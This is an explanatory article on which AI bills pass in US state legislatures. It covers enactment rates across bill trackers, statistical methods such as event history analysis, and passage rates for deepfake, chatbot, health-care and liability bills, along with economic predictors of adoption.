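# What predicts which AI bills pass in US state legislatures

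## How does an AI bill become state law, and how is its success studied?

State legislatures write most of the binding law on artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States. For 2023 to 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) lists one federal law and 27 state laws, from 14 states, that bear on companies building or using AI. Most state AI bills do not pass. In 2025, state legislators introduced 1,208 bills touching on AI, and 145 of them, about one in eight, became law, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a public tracker run by MultiState, a firm that follows bills for paying clients.

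Political scientists study what separates the 145 from the other thousand or so as part of a wider question about why some governments adopt a new policy early, others late and others never. An AI bill is a proposed state law that mainly concerns AI or automated decisions, but trackers define the category quite differently, and the differences matter a good deal.

### From introduction to signature

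A bill starts when a legislator, its sponsor, files the text in one of the legislature's two chambers (Nebraska has only one). The chamber's leaders send the bill to a committee that handles its subject, and the committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing. Committee members can amend the bill, reject it or vote to advance it. A bill that would cost the state money often has to pass a fiscal committee too. The bill then goes to the floor, where the whole chamber votes. If it passes, it goes to the other chamber and starts again in committee. If the second chamber changes the text, the two chambers have to agree on a single version before it reaches the governor, who can sign it, veto it or, in most states, let it become law without signing it. Legislatures can override a veto, usually with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but they seldom do.

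Colorado's Senate Bill (SB) 189 of 2026 passed quickly, after much of the bargaining had taken place before the sponsor filed it. The bill rewrote the state's 2024 AI law, which industry groups had criticized and which had not yet taken effect. Governor Jared Polis had organized a working group on the law the previous autumn, and the group released recommended legislation in March. MultiState's *Weekly Updates* (2026) reported that the Senate had approved a rewrite by 34 votes to 1 by May 8, which left the House until adjournment on May 13 to act. The House passed it, and Polis quickly signed it.

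Few bills have that kind of backing, and most never get a floor vote. In many states, committee chairs don't have to schedule hearings, so a bill can fail without a hearing and without any legislator going on record against it. Many legislatures meet for only a few months, and four (Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas) did not convene in 2026, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026). Legislatures also set deadlines within the session. In California, May 15 was the last day for fiscal committees to advance bills from their own chamber, and a digest on LexBlog (2026) counted 17 privacy and AI bills that advanced as the deadline approached. Legislators also file bills they do not expect to pass, to state a position or begin a debate that will take several years. Several legislators may file competing bills on the same subject, and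 at most one is likely to pass.

AI bills can fail at any stage. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) report in *The State of State AI* that among the 2025 bills on "high-risk" AI, meaning systems that help make decisions with serious effects on people's lives, 19 never moved past introduction and only 5 got beyond one chamber. Connecticut's Senate passed SB 2 in 2025 after cutting a broad framework down to mostly transparency rules, but the bill still did not become law. In California, fewer than half of the 96 AI bills of 2026 cleared both chambers. Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia vetoed the one broad bill on algorithmic discrimination that came close to enactment in 2025, according to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025).

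In some states, a bill left unfinished one year can carry over to the next. Most states work in two-year sessions that start in odd-numbered years. According to MultiState, 23 of the 44 states that entered the second year of such a session in 2026 let unfinished bills from 2025 carry over. In the other 21, those bills died, and sponsors had to refile them to try again. Carryover makes success harder to count. If a sponsor files a bill in 2025 in a carry-over state and the governor signs it in 2026, a tally for 2025 alone counts it as a failure, while a tally for 2026 includes the law but not its introduction, unless the tracker adds carried-over bills to the new year's total.

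### Kinds of AI bill

A consumer-protection bill protects people from harmful uses of AI, such as discrimination, deception or unsafe chatbots. One example is California's SB 243 of 2025, which covers companion chatbots, programs that users turn to for friendship or emotional support. It requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. A comprehensive bill is a consumer-protection bill that covers AI used in important decisions across many sectors. The standard example is Colorado's SB 205 of 2024, a law that SB 189 later replaced.

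Frontier-safety bills would require the few companies that develop the most advanced AI models to reduce or disclose the risk of severe harm. California's SB 53 of 2025 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework for its models and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using those models internally. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-safety laws (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

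Other bills put no duty on private companies. Economic-development bills try to build up the industry, as Utah's SB 96 of 2020 did by creating a partnership between the state's universities and private firms for joint AI work. Government-use bills bind public bodies, as California's SB 524 of 2025 does by requiring police agencies to disclose when AI wrote all or part of a report. Government-use bills are common. Public-sector governance was the largest theme in the University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025*, with 223 bills in a preliminary dataset of more than 1,000.

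These kinds of bill overlap, and researchers sort them differently. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024), the main statistical study of AI bills, uses only two classes. Two coders read each bill independently, then met to settle unclear cases. They classed a bill as consumer protection if its text mentioned safeguarding the public from misuse of AI, barred the use of AI for illegal discrimination, or promoted equality of opportunity. The study treats the other class as essentially economic development, but it contains every bill that didn't meet the consumer-protection criteria. Colorado's SB 113 of 2022, on how state agencies use facial recognition, counts as consumer protection here, although a tracker that sorts laws by whom they bind would put it under government use. The study has no separate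 class for frontier-safety bills.

A bill can also become a different kind of bill before it passes. As introduced, Texas's HB 149 of 2025 imposed many duties on private companies. Legislators removed most of them or limited them to the public sector, leaving some broad transparency rules. A tally of bills counts HB 149 as one success but doesn't show how much of the original text survived.

### How the dataset changes the enactment rate

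The enactment rate is the share of introduced bills that become law within a stated period and dataset. The table compares four such rates.

| Dataset | Period | What it takes in | Bills | Laws | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) list, in Parinandi and colleagues | 2018–2022 | State legislation related to AI, on any subject | 181 | 27 | 14.9% |
| MultiState | 2024 | AI on a broad definition, including self-driving cars, facial recognition, study groups and budget items | 635 | 99 | 15.6% |
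| MultiState | 2025 | The same | 1,208 | 145 | 12.0% |
| Gluck and colleagues | 2025, to October | Bills that could affect private companies, directly or indirectly | 210 | 20 (9 of them unsigned) | 9.5% |

The list used in the first row is kept by the NCSL, an association that serves state legislatures. Judging by the laws that Parinandi and colleagues describe, it appears to cover a wide range of measures: a New Jersey study of AI's effect on economic growth, a Colorado ban on discriminatory insurance algorithms, and an Idaho law on algorithms in bail and sentencing. The list was last updated on August 26, 2022, before California's governor had finished acting on that year's bills, but the researchers checked each bill's status themselves.

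The last row comes from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy nonprofit. Gluck and colleagues excluded bills that only mention AI in passing, changes to criminal law, and bills on elections, housing, agriculture, workforce investment and public education. They kept bills on government use of AI if these were likely to bind private vendors. The exclusions remove much of what states pass. Of the 144 laws of 2025 in MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, 67 dealt with deepfakes (AI-made images, audio or video that pass for real), often by making some use of them a crime, and only 28 placed specific duties on private developers or users of AI. Some subjects pass far more readily than others, so a dataset's passage rate depends on which bills it includes.

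The rate also depends on what counts as a law. The 20 successes in the last row are bills that the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* describes as "enrolled or enacted", and an enrolled bill is one that both chambers have passed but the governor may not have signed. As of October 2025, governors had signed 11 of the 20, and counting only those gives a rate of 5.2 percent. A count made a few months later would have given a different figure again, because governors can take a long time to sign or veto bills. New York's governor, for example, has until the end of 2026 to act on AI bills that legislators there had passed by mid-June. MultiState's total for 2025 similarly rose from 136 laws on November 21 to 144 at the end of the year and 145 on its current page.

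Trackers that say they count the same thing can report very different totals. According to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), the NCSL tracked 589 private-sector AI bills in 2025, nearly three times the Future of Privacy Forum's 210. For Colorado alone, the legislation tracker CAID (2026) lists 108 bills related to AI, but only 38 with AI as their primary subject. In New York and several other states, sponsors often file the same proposal in both chambers as companion bills, so a pair produces only one law. MultiState counts each New York pair as two bills at introduction but one at passage, which alone halves the measured success rate of any proposal filed that way.

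The best count of laws for 2026 covers only the first half of the year. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, found 109 new AI laws in 29 states by July 1, and listed 28 data-center laws separately. The same team at New York University, which publishes a full-year summary each December, had counted 121 laws by that date in 2025 and 159 by the end of the year. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) puts introductions at more than 1,500, in 45 states, while the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) gives a figure of just over 800, taken from the NCSL's tracker in March. Dividing 109 by 1,500 does not give a reliable passage rate (the result is 7 percent), because the two numbers come from trackers with different definitions, and because in July California's legislature was still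 at work and New York's governor still had many bills to decide on. The latest full-year rate based on a single definition is 12 percent, for 2025.

On a broad count, AI bills seem to pass at about the same rate as other state bills. Their rate is 12 percent, and MultiState estimates that fewer than 15 percent of all state bills become law on average. The question is therefore more why these particular AI bills pass than why so many fail.

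### Event history analysis

An enactment rate describes bills, but researchers who want to know what predicts adoption often study states instead, following each one year by year until it adopts a policy. This method is called event history analysis, and medical statisticians use it to study how long patients survive. It estimates the chance that a state adopts a policy in a given year, if it has not already done so. A state that adopts the policy leaves the pool of states "at risk" of adopting, because it can adopt for the first time only once.

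Suppose 5 of the 50 states pass their first AI law in year one. The adoption probability for that year is 5/50, or 10 percent. In year two, 9 of the remaining 45 states adopt, so the probability is 9/45, or 20 percent. Dividing by all 50 would give 18 percent and understate the pace, because five of those states had already passed their first law. The probability that a state passes no AI law in either year is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which matches the 36 of 50 states still without one.

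To connect the yearly probability with features of a state, researchers usually give it a logistic form. Write h for the probability that a state adopts this year, given that it has not adopted before. Then

log( h / (1 − h) ) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The x's are features such as the unemployment rate or the party in power, and the b's are the weights the model estimates. The quantity h/(1 − h) is the odds of adoption. Using the logarithm of the odds keeps h between 0 and 1 for any values of the x's.

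In the example, the odds of adoption are 1 to 9 (0.10/0.90) in year one and 1 to 4 (0.20/0.80) in year two, an increase by a factor of 2.25. The data file has one row for each state in each year that it is still in the pool, or 95 rows in total (50 plus 45). The 14 rows where a state adopts contain a 1, and the other 81 contain a 0. Software then finds the weights that make this pattern of ones and zeros most probable. If the only feature is a marker for year two, the weights are a = −2.20 and b = 0.81, the logarithm of 2.25.

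The model can also include unemployment, with an invented weight of −0.5 for each percentage point. One extra point then multiplies the odds of adoption by about 0.61. This lowers a 20 percent chance of adopting to about 13 percent, and a 10 percent chance to about 6 percent. Because the same weight can produce different drops in percentage points, a logistic coefficient is hard to interpret until someone converts it to probabilities.

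Parinandi and colleagues start their analysis in 2017 and run two versions of the model, one that drops a state from the data after its first AI law and one that keeps it in so that it can adopt again. Both include about fifteen features, from income per person to the number of earlier AI bills in the state. The researchers cluster the standard errors by state because one state's successive years resemble each other and so carry less information than the same number of unrelated cases. They also rerun the analysis with two other outcomes. The first is whether legislators introduced a bill, since the states that propose AI laws may not be the ones that pass them. The second is a scale of progress, with 0 for no bill, 1 for introduction, 2 for passage in one chamber, 3 for passage in both and 4 for the governor's approval.

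### Pairs, votes and combinations

Event history models treat influence between states rather crudely, for instance by including whether a neighbor has already adopted. A dyadic model examines influence directly by pairing each possible follower with each possible leader. The outcome is 1 if the follower adopts what the leader already has, and the features describe the pair, such as a shared border, the same party in power or similar incomes. In the invented example, year two has 45 possible followers and 5 leaders, which makes 225 pairs. Nine states adopt, and each now matches all five leaders, so the data show 45 cases of "following" that come from only nine decisions to adopt. A model that treats the 225 pairs as independent evidence will greatly understate the uncertainty in its estimates, so researchers have to correct for the repetition. A harder problem is that two states may pass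 similar laws because both are reacting to the same scandal or new product, without either influencing the other.

Roll-call models use recorded votes, or roll calls, to estimate the probability that an individual legislator votes yes, given the legislator's party, ideology and committee seats and conditions in the state. Parinandi and colleagues gathered more than 1,700 individual votes from 32 roll calls between 2019 and 2022, mostly on final passage. This sample is much larger than 50 states can offer, but votes on the same bill are not independent, and the researchers fit versions of the model that allow for differences between bills. The method is good at finding party divisions, but it doesn't capture what happens before a bill reaches a vote. Leaders rarely call a final vote they expect to lose, so bills that get one usually pass, and the many bills that die in committee leave no floor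 votes to study.

Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) looks for combinations of conditions shared by cases with the same outcome, rather than giving each condition a separate weight. The researcher first decides whether each state has each condition, such as one-party control, a full-time legislature and a large technology industry, and then lists every possible combination. Three conditions give eight combinations. Suppose six states have both one-party control and a full-time legislature, and five of those six passed an AI law. The combination then has a consistency of 5/6, or 83 percent. If ten states passed such a law altogether, its coverage is 5/10, meaning that it accounts for half of the adoptions. If the result is the same with and without a large technology industry, the researcher drops that condition. QCA is useful when different combinations of conditions can lead to the same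 law. However, changing the cut-off for "full-time" can reclassify a few states and alter the results, and six conditions already produce 64 combinations, so with 50 states some combinations will have no cases.

### What fifty states cannot show

All four methods have too few cases to work with. In the invented example, the adoption probability doubled from one year to the next, but 5 adoptions out of 50 are consistent with any underlying probability from about 3 to 22 percent, and 9 out of 45 with any from about 10 to 35 percent. These ranges overlap, so the doubling could be luck. In the real data, Parinandi and colleagues had 27 enacted bills, but fewer first adoptions because some states passed more than one bill. With some fifteen features, that is under two adoptions per feature, while a common rule of thumb is about ten. They had to leave out one feature, whether a single party controlled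 both chambers, because it predicted adoption perfectly. This is a symptom of the small sample, and it means the logistic model cannot assign the feature a finite weight.

The small number of adoptions also makes a null result ambiguous. When a study finds no significant link between, say, a neighboring state's law and a state's own, the link may not exist, or it may be too weak to detect with only a few dozen adoptions.

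Political conditions are also not randomly assigned to states, a problem that having more states to study would not solve. States with full-time legislatures tend to be populous, and some of them, California above all, are also home to AI companies. If such states pass more AI laws, the cause could be the legislators' time and staff, the size of the economy, the presence of the industry, or some mixture. A regression can separate these causes only to the extent that some states have one without the others. Matching states in pairs, analyzing individual votes, or listing combinations of conditions still relies on the same historical record, so researchers cannot observe what the same state would have done in the same year with a different legislature.

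## Which kinds of AI bill pass most often?

In 2025, state legislatures passed more than a fifth of their bills on deepfakes and about a fifth of those on state agencies' own use of AI. Most other kinds of AI bill passed much less often, and nearly all of the broad bills that would have put heavy duties on companies in many industries failed. It is hard to tell how much of this difference comes from a bill's subject and how much from its strictness, because the subjects that pass most often are also ones where a law can punish a wrongdoer or direct a state agency without requiring much of companies.

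### Enactment rates by subject

Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, sorted 386 bills from 2025 into three themes, using a tracker kept by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They counted 44 of 114 governance bills (38.6 percent) as passed, compared with 15.5 percent of bills on transparency and trust and a lower share of bills on protecting individuals. They suspect that governance bills, which mostly set up structures to oversee government operations, meet little ideological resistance, while bills to protect individuals force legislators to decide what counts as fair.

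These rates depend heavily on how many bills were still undecided. On October 20, 2025, when the data end, 64 of the 114 governance bills and 80 percent of the transparency bills still counted as active, meaning they had neither passed nor failed. Of the 50 governance bills with an outcome, 44 (88 percent) passed. Of the transparency bills with an outcome, about 78 percent passed. Most of the gap between the overall pass rates of 38.6 and 15.5 percent therefore comes from the larger share of governance bills that had reached an outcome.

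Success rates of 78 and 88 percent are implausible for state bills of any kind, which suggests that the tracker recorded passage more reliably than failure. Most legislatures had adjourned by late October, and only some states carry unfinished bills over. The number of "active" bills on a subject therefore depends partly on where legislators introduced them. The figures do support the narrower claim that more governance bills than others had become law by that date.

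MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) gives passage rates by subject for the same year. *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), from Manatt Health, a law firm's health-care arm, gives similar counts for 2026 bills that affect health care.

| Subject | Tracker and period | Bills | Laws | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | MultiState, 2025 | 301 | 68 | 23% |
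| State government's use of AI | MultiState, 2025 | 64 | 13 | 20% |
| Health care | MultiState, 2025 | 83 | 9 | 11% |
| Clinical care | Manatt Health, first half of 2026 | 46 | 7 | 15% |
| Health insurers' use of AI | Manatt Health, first half of 2026 | 45 | 6 | 13% |
| Chatbots | Manatt Health, first half of 2026 | 86 | 8 | 9% |
| Liability for harm from AI | Manatt Health, first half of 2026 | about 20 | 0 | 0% |

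Bills on government's own use of AI also pass relatively often here, although at about half the rate of governance bills in the Brookings data. The 2026 rates are provisional because California and New York had not finished acting on the year's bills.

### Did any sexual-deepfake bills pass in 2025?

Deepfake bills top the table, but Brookings researchers Dawson, Desouza and colleagues (2025), in *How different states are approaching AI*, counted 53 bills on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material and 33 on elections, and found that governors had signed none of them by June 27, 2025. Denford and colleagues repeated the finding about sexual images in March 2026 without updating it.

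Other trackers contradict the Brookings count. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025), from a nonprofit encyclopedia of US politics, counted 42 new laws on sexually explicit deepfakes by July 10, less than two weeks after the Brookings cut-off. Governors may have signed some of these laws after the cut-off, but at least one is dated before it. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker 2025 Enacted Legislation* gives a date of June 20 for Texas's SB 20, which makes it a crime to possess or promote obscene images that appear to show a child. The zero for elections is also wrong. Public Citizen's *Tracker*, a bill-by-bill record kept by the consumer advocacy group, shows that South Dakota, Kentucky, North Dakota and Montana enacted election-deepfake laws between March and May.

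The more likely explanation is that the trackers cover different bills. Ballotpedia tracked 335 deepfake bills that year, compared with 86 in the two Brookings categories. Ballotpedia's staff search by keyword and then read the bills, and they include those that refer only to computer-generated images. Many states dealt with sexual deepfakes by extending existing laws, according to WashU Law's *Explicit Images*, and a tracker built around the term "artificial intelligence" can easily miss an amendment to a criminal code. The NCSL's list doesn't settle the question, because Gluck and colleagues break down its 1,033 bills from 2025 by subject but not by outcome. They found that about 3 percent dealt mainly with child sexual abuse material.

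The figure of zero may be accurate for the 53 bills on Brookings's list, but it is badly wrong for deepfake legislation as a whole. Brookings's *States are legislating AI but a moratorium could stall their progress* itself reports that more than half of the states have legislated on deepfakes, especially sexual ones.

The list's figure for employment should also be read with caution. Dawson and colleagues counted 6 of 13 employment bills as signed, the highest rate of any subject they reported. But MultiState reviewed the year's laws and found that none of those binding private companies were aimed at employers' use of AI. Gluck and colleagues found only one employment bill that had passed both chambers, California's SB 7, which the governor later vetoed.

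### Deepfakes

Nearly every state has a law on sexual deepfakes. Ballotpedia counted 32 states with one in January 2025, 45 by that July and 48 a year later (Ryan 2026, *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*). Public Citizen's *Tracker* of bills on intimate deepfakes shows laws in all states but Alaska, Missouri, New Mexico and Ohio on October 20, 2025, the day the Brookings data end. About a third of the roughly 270 bills it lists from several sessions became law.

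Most state laws on sexual deepfakes make it a crime to create or share a fake sexual image of a real person, or let the victim sue the person who did. In 36 states, they cover images of both adults and children. A few also apply to companies. For instance, Texas's SB 441 requires apps and websites to remove a sexual deepfake within 72 hours of a reasonable request. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 gives platforms 48 hours, but it leaves the state laws in force.

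Laws on election deepfakes have spread less widely. Only five states had one before 2024, and Montana became the 25th in May 2025, according to Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. Five more states joined in 2026 (Louisiana, Maine, Maryland, Tennessee and Vermont), which brought the total to 33 by late October. The total includes Massachusetts, whose law expired in early 2025, and Hawaii, where a court struck the law down. Several of the five states that joined in 2026 needed more than one attempt. Louisiana's governor had vetoed two bills in 2024, and a Maryland bill passed both chambers in 2025 but did not become law.

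In most of these states, a campaign may use a political deepfake if it carries a label. Four states ban deceptive deepfakes even with a label, and laws that apply only near an election usually cover the 90 days before it, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. In Alabama, a first offense is a misdemeanor and a repeat offense is a felony, though a disclaimer protects the distributor, according to Orrick's *US AI Law Tracker*. Courts have blocked California's laws on free-speech grounds, and the state has appealed.

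None of these trackers tallies floor votes, so there is no typical margin to report for deepfake, chatbot or health-care bills. Sponsorship gives a rough idea of how widely legislators support them. According to Ballotpedia's mid-2025 figures, 30 of 106 deepfake bills with sponsors from both parties became law (28 percent), compared with 29 of 229 with sponsors from only one party (13 percent). Public Citizen says that election-deepfake laws had bipartisan support in every state that passed one. The few margins available are wide. For example, LexBlog reported that the Oklahoma House voted 94–2 in 2026 for a bill on AI personhood.

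Legislators agree readily on deepfake bills because, CAID argues, a fabricated political ad is a concrete harm with clear victims and fits easily into existing election law. Much the same is true of sexual deepfakes and criminal law. The pace has slowed a little, from 64 new deepfake laws by July 2025 to 58 by the same point in 2026, perhaps because so few states still lack one.

### Chatbots

Chatbot laws are newer. The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists laws from 2025 in five states: California, Maine, New Hampshire, New York and Utah. By August 2026 it listed 15 states. Election-deepfake laws spread at about the same pace after the start of 2024. The tracker covers only laws that explicitly define or target chatbots, so it leaves out some related ones, such as Illinois's 2025 limits on AI in therapy.

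Chatbot laws have spread quickly between states even though most chatbot bills fail. Eleven of the 16 laws on the August list date from 2026, and California's governor signed two more chatbot bills in September. The November edition of the Future of Privacy Forum's tracker puts the number of chatbot bills introduced that year at about 126, in 37 states. Only about one in ten therefore passed, a much lower rate than for deepfake bills, and the laws spread quickly because many states took up the subject at once. Their lead sponsors include Democrats in Connecticut and Washington and Republicans in Georgia and Nebraska.

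Most of the laws require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Georgia's SB 540 requires a reminder every three hours, and every hour for minors. Six of the eight chatbot laws that Manatt Health counted in the first half of 2026 require operators to detect signs of suicidal thinking or another mental health crisis and respond, for example by referring the user to a crisis line. Colorado, Georgia and Idaho also forbid chatbots from presenting themselves as mental health care providers. Several states add rules for minors, such as limits on sexual content and on features designed to keep children talking, and tools for parents. New York requires age checks before anyone can use an AI companion.

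### Health care

States have passed many laws on AI in health care, but no single model has spread to nearly every state. Legislators in 47 states introduced over 250 AI bills affecting health care in 2025, and 34 became law in 21 states, according to Manatt's *2025 AI Policy and Health Care Priorities In Review*. In 2026 legislators introduced over 280, and 29 had become law in 20 states by about midyear. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* lists slightly more, with 33 laws in 22 states. Texas and Nevada passed health care AI laws in 2025 and held no regular session in 2026, so at least 24 states now have such a law. The enactment rate was at most 14 percent in 2025 and about 10 to 12 percent in 2026, close to the average for AI bills. These counts include some of the chatbot laws.

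The laws on insurers share a basic rule that a company can't use AI alone to deny care. Nebraska, Maryland and Texas adopted versions in 2025, and Alabama, Colorado, Georgia and Minnesota followed in 2026. Washington's SB 5395 goes further and lets only a licensed physician or other health professional refuse a request on grounds of medical necessity, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026). Indiana and Illinois restricted the use of AI without a clinician's review for downcoding, a newer practice in which an insurer reclassifies a claim as a cheaper service.

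The laws on clinical care mostly concern therapy. Colorado and Maine let therapists use AI for administrative or supplementary support but do not let it make treatment decisions on its own or talk to clients in the therapist's place. Both require written notice and consent before AI records or transcribes a session. Louisiana and Rhode Island require providers to tell patients when AI is recording or documenting a visit.

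### Strict duties and unpopular subjects

Bills that impose no requirements on companies pass more often. MultiState had counted 136 AI laws by November 2025, and 110 of them put no mandate on private developers or users. Of those 110, 65 dealt with deepfakes, 19 bound only public bodies, and 26 contained no mandate at all, such as a Mississippi law on an AI task force. The remaining 26 laws bound companies, mostly in one industry or for one use.

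Turning those counts into passage rates also requires the number of bills of each kind that legislators introduced. Gluck and colleagues report that about 30 percent of the AI bills on the NCSL's 2025 list set an obligation for industry. If the same share holds for MultiState's 1,136 bills, about 342 set such an obligation, and 26 of those passed, or 8 percent. Of the roughly 794 other bills, 110 passed, or 14 percent.

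Deepfake bills appear to account for most of that gap. Excluding the 301 deepfake bills, 65 of which became law, leaves about 493 bills that put no duties on companies. Of these, 45 became law, or 9 percent, compared with 8 percent of the bills that do put duties on companies. The estimate is rough because it combines two trackers with different definitions and assumes that no deepfake bill puts duties on companies. Some do regulate platforms, and moving those to the other group would narrow the gap further. Still, the estimate suggests that a bill gains little advantage just from sparing companies.

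Passage rates differ widely by the duty a bill imposes, and notice requirements pass most easily. Gluck and colleagues found that telling people when they are dealing with AI was the most common safeguard in the 2025 laws on particular uses of AI. Duties to assess or manage risk were rarer, and legislators often softened them. Utah's HB 452 gives suppliers of mental health chatbots a legal defense if they keep a safeguards policy, but does not require one. Montana's SB 212 requires a risk policy for AI that controls critical infrastructure, but accepts a plan that the operator prepared under federal rules. Comprehensive bills, which usually require risk assessments, all failed in 2025.

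Bills on liability seem to do worst. Manatt Health counted roughly 20 of them in 2026, and none had passed by mid-year, while 7 of 46 bills on clinical care had. One of the liability bills would have made chatbot providers pay for injuries even if they had acted with reasonable care. Another would have kept AI companies potentially liable when a doctor failed to override a faulty output. The numbers are small, however. If each of 20 bills had a 10 percent chance of passing, about the rate for health-care AI bills as a whole, all 20 would fail about 12 percent of the time. Gluck and colleagues report that 26 percent of the "liability and accountability" bills of 2025 passed, but their category also includes bills that help companies by giving them legal defenses or letting them test products under a regulator's supervision.

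A right to sue can pass as part of a bill on a popular subject. According to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026), Oregon's 2026 chatbot law lets people sue for damages in amounts the law sets, and a Tennessee law on AI in health care, signed at about the same time, also allows private lawsuits.

A law's strictness is also partly a result of bargaining. Legislators in Arizona and Connecticut removed the rules on insurers' use of AI from two health bills in 2025, and governors signed what was left. Comparing the final texts of laws with the original texts of failed bills will therefore overstate how much strictness hurts a bill's chances, because some of the laws also began as strict bills.

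It is fairer to compare strict and mild bills on one subject in one state, and California offers two such cases. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, which requires disclosures and self-harm protocols for companion chatbots, but vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's use of them. Engine reported that AB 1064's backers turned it into a ballot initiative. On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), it is the only US law that requires companion-chatbot operators to conduct a comprehensive risk assessment for child users and submit to independent child-safety audits. It also requires age verification and limits by default how long a child can chat. A child who suffers actual harm can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. The other bills covered in WilmerHale's *California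 Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) leave enforcement solely to public officials.

A bill on a subject that alarms the public thus became law with provisions for audits, age checks and lawsuits. This is good evidence that bills with strict duties can still pass, at least in California. The state also addressed audits separately through AB 1405 and SB 813, which made it the third state, after Connecticut and Virginia, with a state-recognized framework for independent audits of AI.

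The second case is an employment bill, so public alarm about children can't explain the result. Newsom vetoed SB 7 in 2025 but signed a different version, SB 947, on September 30, 2026. SB 947 forbids employers to discipline or fire a worker based solely on an automated system's output, a ban no other state has. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate the output and the worker must receive a notice. The state's labor federation sponsored the bill, and the business group CalChamber led the opposition, objecting to "overly broad definitions or undefined standards." The governor and the subject were the same in both years, so the revised duties may explain why he signed the second bill. But the politics of AI had also changed, and two bills are too few to separate the effects.

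## Do economic conditions and legislative resources predict AI laws?

From 2017 to 2022, a state was less likely to pass an AI law when its unemployment was high, and somewhat more likely if it had a large economy. Parinandi and colleagues found both patterns in the statistical study that later research on AI bills builds on. The pandemic may account for much of the unemployment result. In research that follows bills instead of states, large, rich states introduce many AI bills, but each bill seems less likely to pass. Researchers disagree about whether full-time, well-staffed legislatures pass more AI laws.

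### Unemployment, inflation and economic size

Parinandi and colleagues tested four economic features: income per person, the state's unemployment rate, its share of the national economy, and the US inflation rate. They also tested life expectancy and the share of adults with a bachelor's degree as measures of human capital (the population's health and skills). They thought education could work in either direction, because a less educated workforce might fear automation and demand regulation, but a state might also need educated citizens to work out what an AI law should contain. The other features covered the parties, neighboring states' laws, the legislature's resources, the calendar year, and the number of AI bills the state had already considered.

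Income, life expectancy and education showed no clear link with adoption, but higher unemployment and higher inflation were each linked with lower odds of adoption. The table converts the published coefficients into multipliers of the odds, so 0.5 halves the odds and 2 doubles them. The last column comes from the supplement to *Investigating the Politics and Content of U.S. State Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, which models how far bills advance. A p-value is the probability of finding an association at least this strong by chance if no association existed, and "n.s." marks p-values of 0.10 or more.

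| Change in the state | First AI law | Any AI law | Introducing a bill | Reaching a higher stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, 1 point higher | 0.35 (p<0.05) | 0.39 (p<0.05) | 0.66 (p<0.01) | 0.68 (p<0.01) |
| US inflation, 1 point higher | 0.08 (p<0.01) | 0.27 (p<0.01) | 0.50 (p<0.10) | 0.22 (p<0.01) |
| Share of US economy, 1 point higher | 1.35 (p<0.10) | 1.23 (p<0.10) | 1.01 (n.s.) | 1.38 (p<0.01) |
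| Legislative professionalism, 0.1 higher | 1.41 (n.s.) | 1.05 (n.s.) | 1.75 (n.s.) | 0.81 (p<0.10) |

The third row is correct only if the researchers measured economic share in percentage points. The fourth uses the Squire index, which compares a legislature's pay, session length and staff with those of Congress on a scale from 0 to 1. No two states differ by a full point, so the table uses a difference of a tenth of a point.

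The unemployment figure in the last column shows how such a model works. The outcome is the 0-to-4 scale of a bill's progress. Read as an ordered logistic model, in line with the logistic models in the main article, it has one equation for each step:

log( odds of getting beyond stage k ) = aₖ − 0.387 × unemployment + …

The model uses the same weight on unemployment at every stage, although the starting level aₖ differs. One extra percentage point of unemployment therefore multiplies the odds of reaching any given higher stage by e^(−0.387), or 0.68. Suppose a state has a 20 percent chance of getting an AI bill through both chambers, which is odds of 0.25. With one more point of unemployment, the odds fall to 0.17 and the chance to about 14.5 percent. With three more points, the chance is about 7 percent. The estimate has a standard error of 0.148, so the 95 percent confidence interval for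 the multiplier is about 0.51 to 0.91. Over that range, one more point of unemployment would lower the 20 percent chance to between about 11 and 18.5 percent.

The association with a first law looks stronger (0.35) but is much less certain, with a range from about 0.13 to 0.96. Each AI bill a state had already considered roughly doubled the odds of a first law, which fits the common pattern of sponsors trying again. That link disappeared when the model allowed states to adopt more than once.

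### Fear of seeming indifferent to jobs

Parinandi and colleagues attribute the negative results to what they call optics. Voters may think AI destroys jobs, so legislators don't want to be seen embracing it when many people are out of work. They suggest that when inflation is high, voters may be less open to disruptive policies and businesses may be less tolerant of new rules. In *Making AI policy* (2025), a Niskanen Center podcast interview, Parinandi added that lawmakers want to avoid blame for policies that the public might think displace workers.

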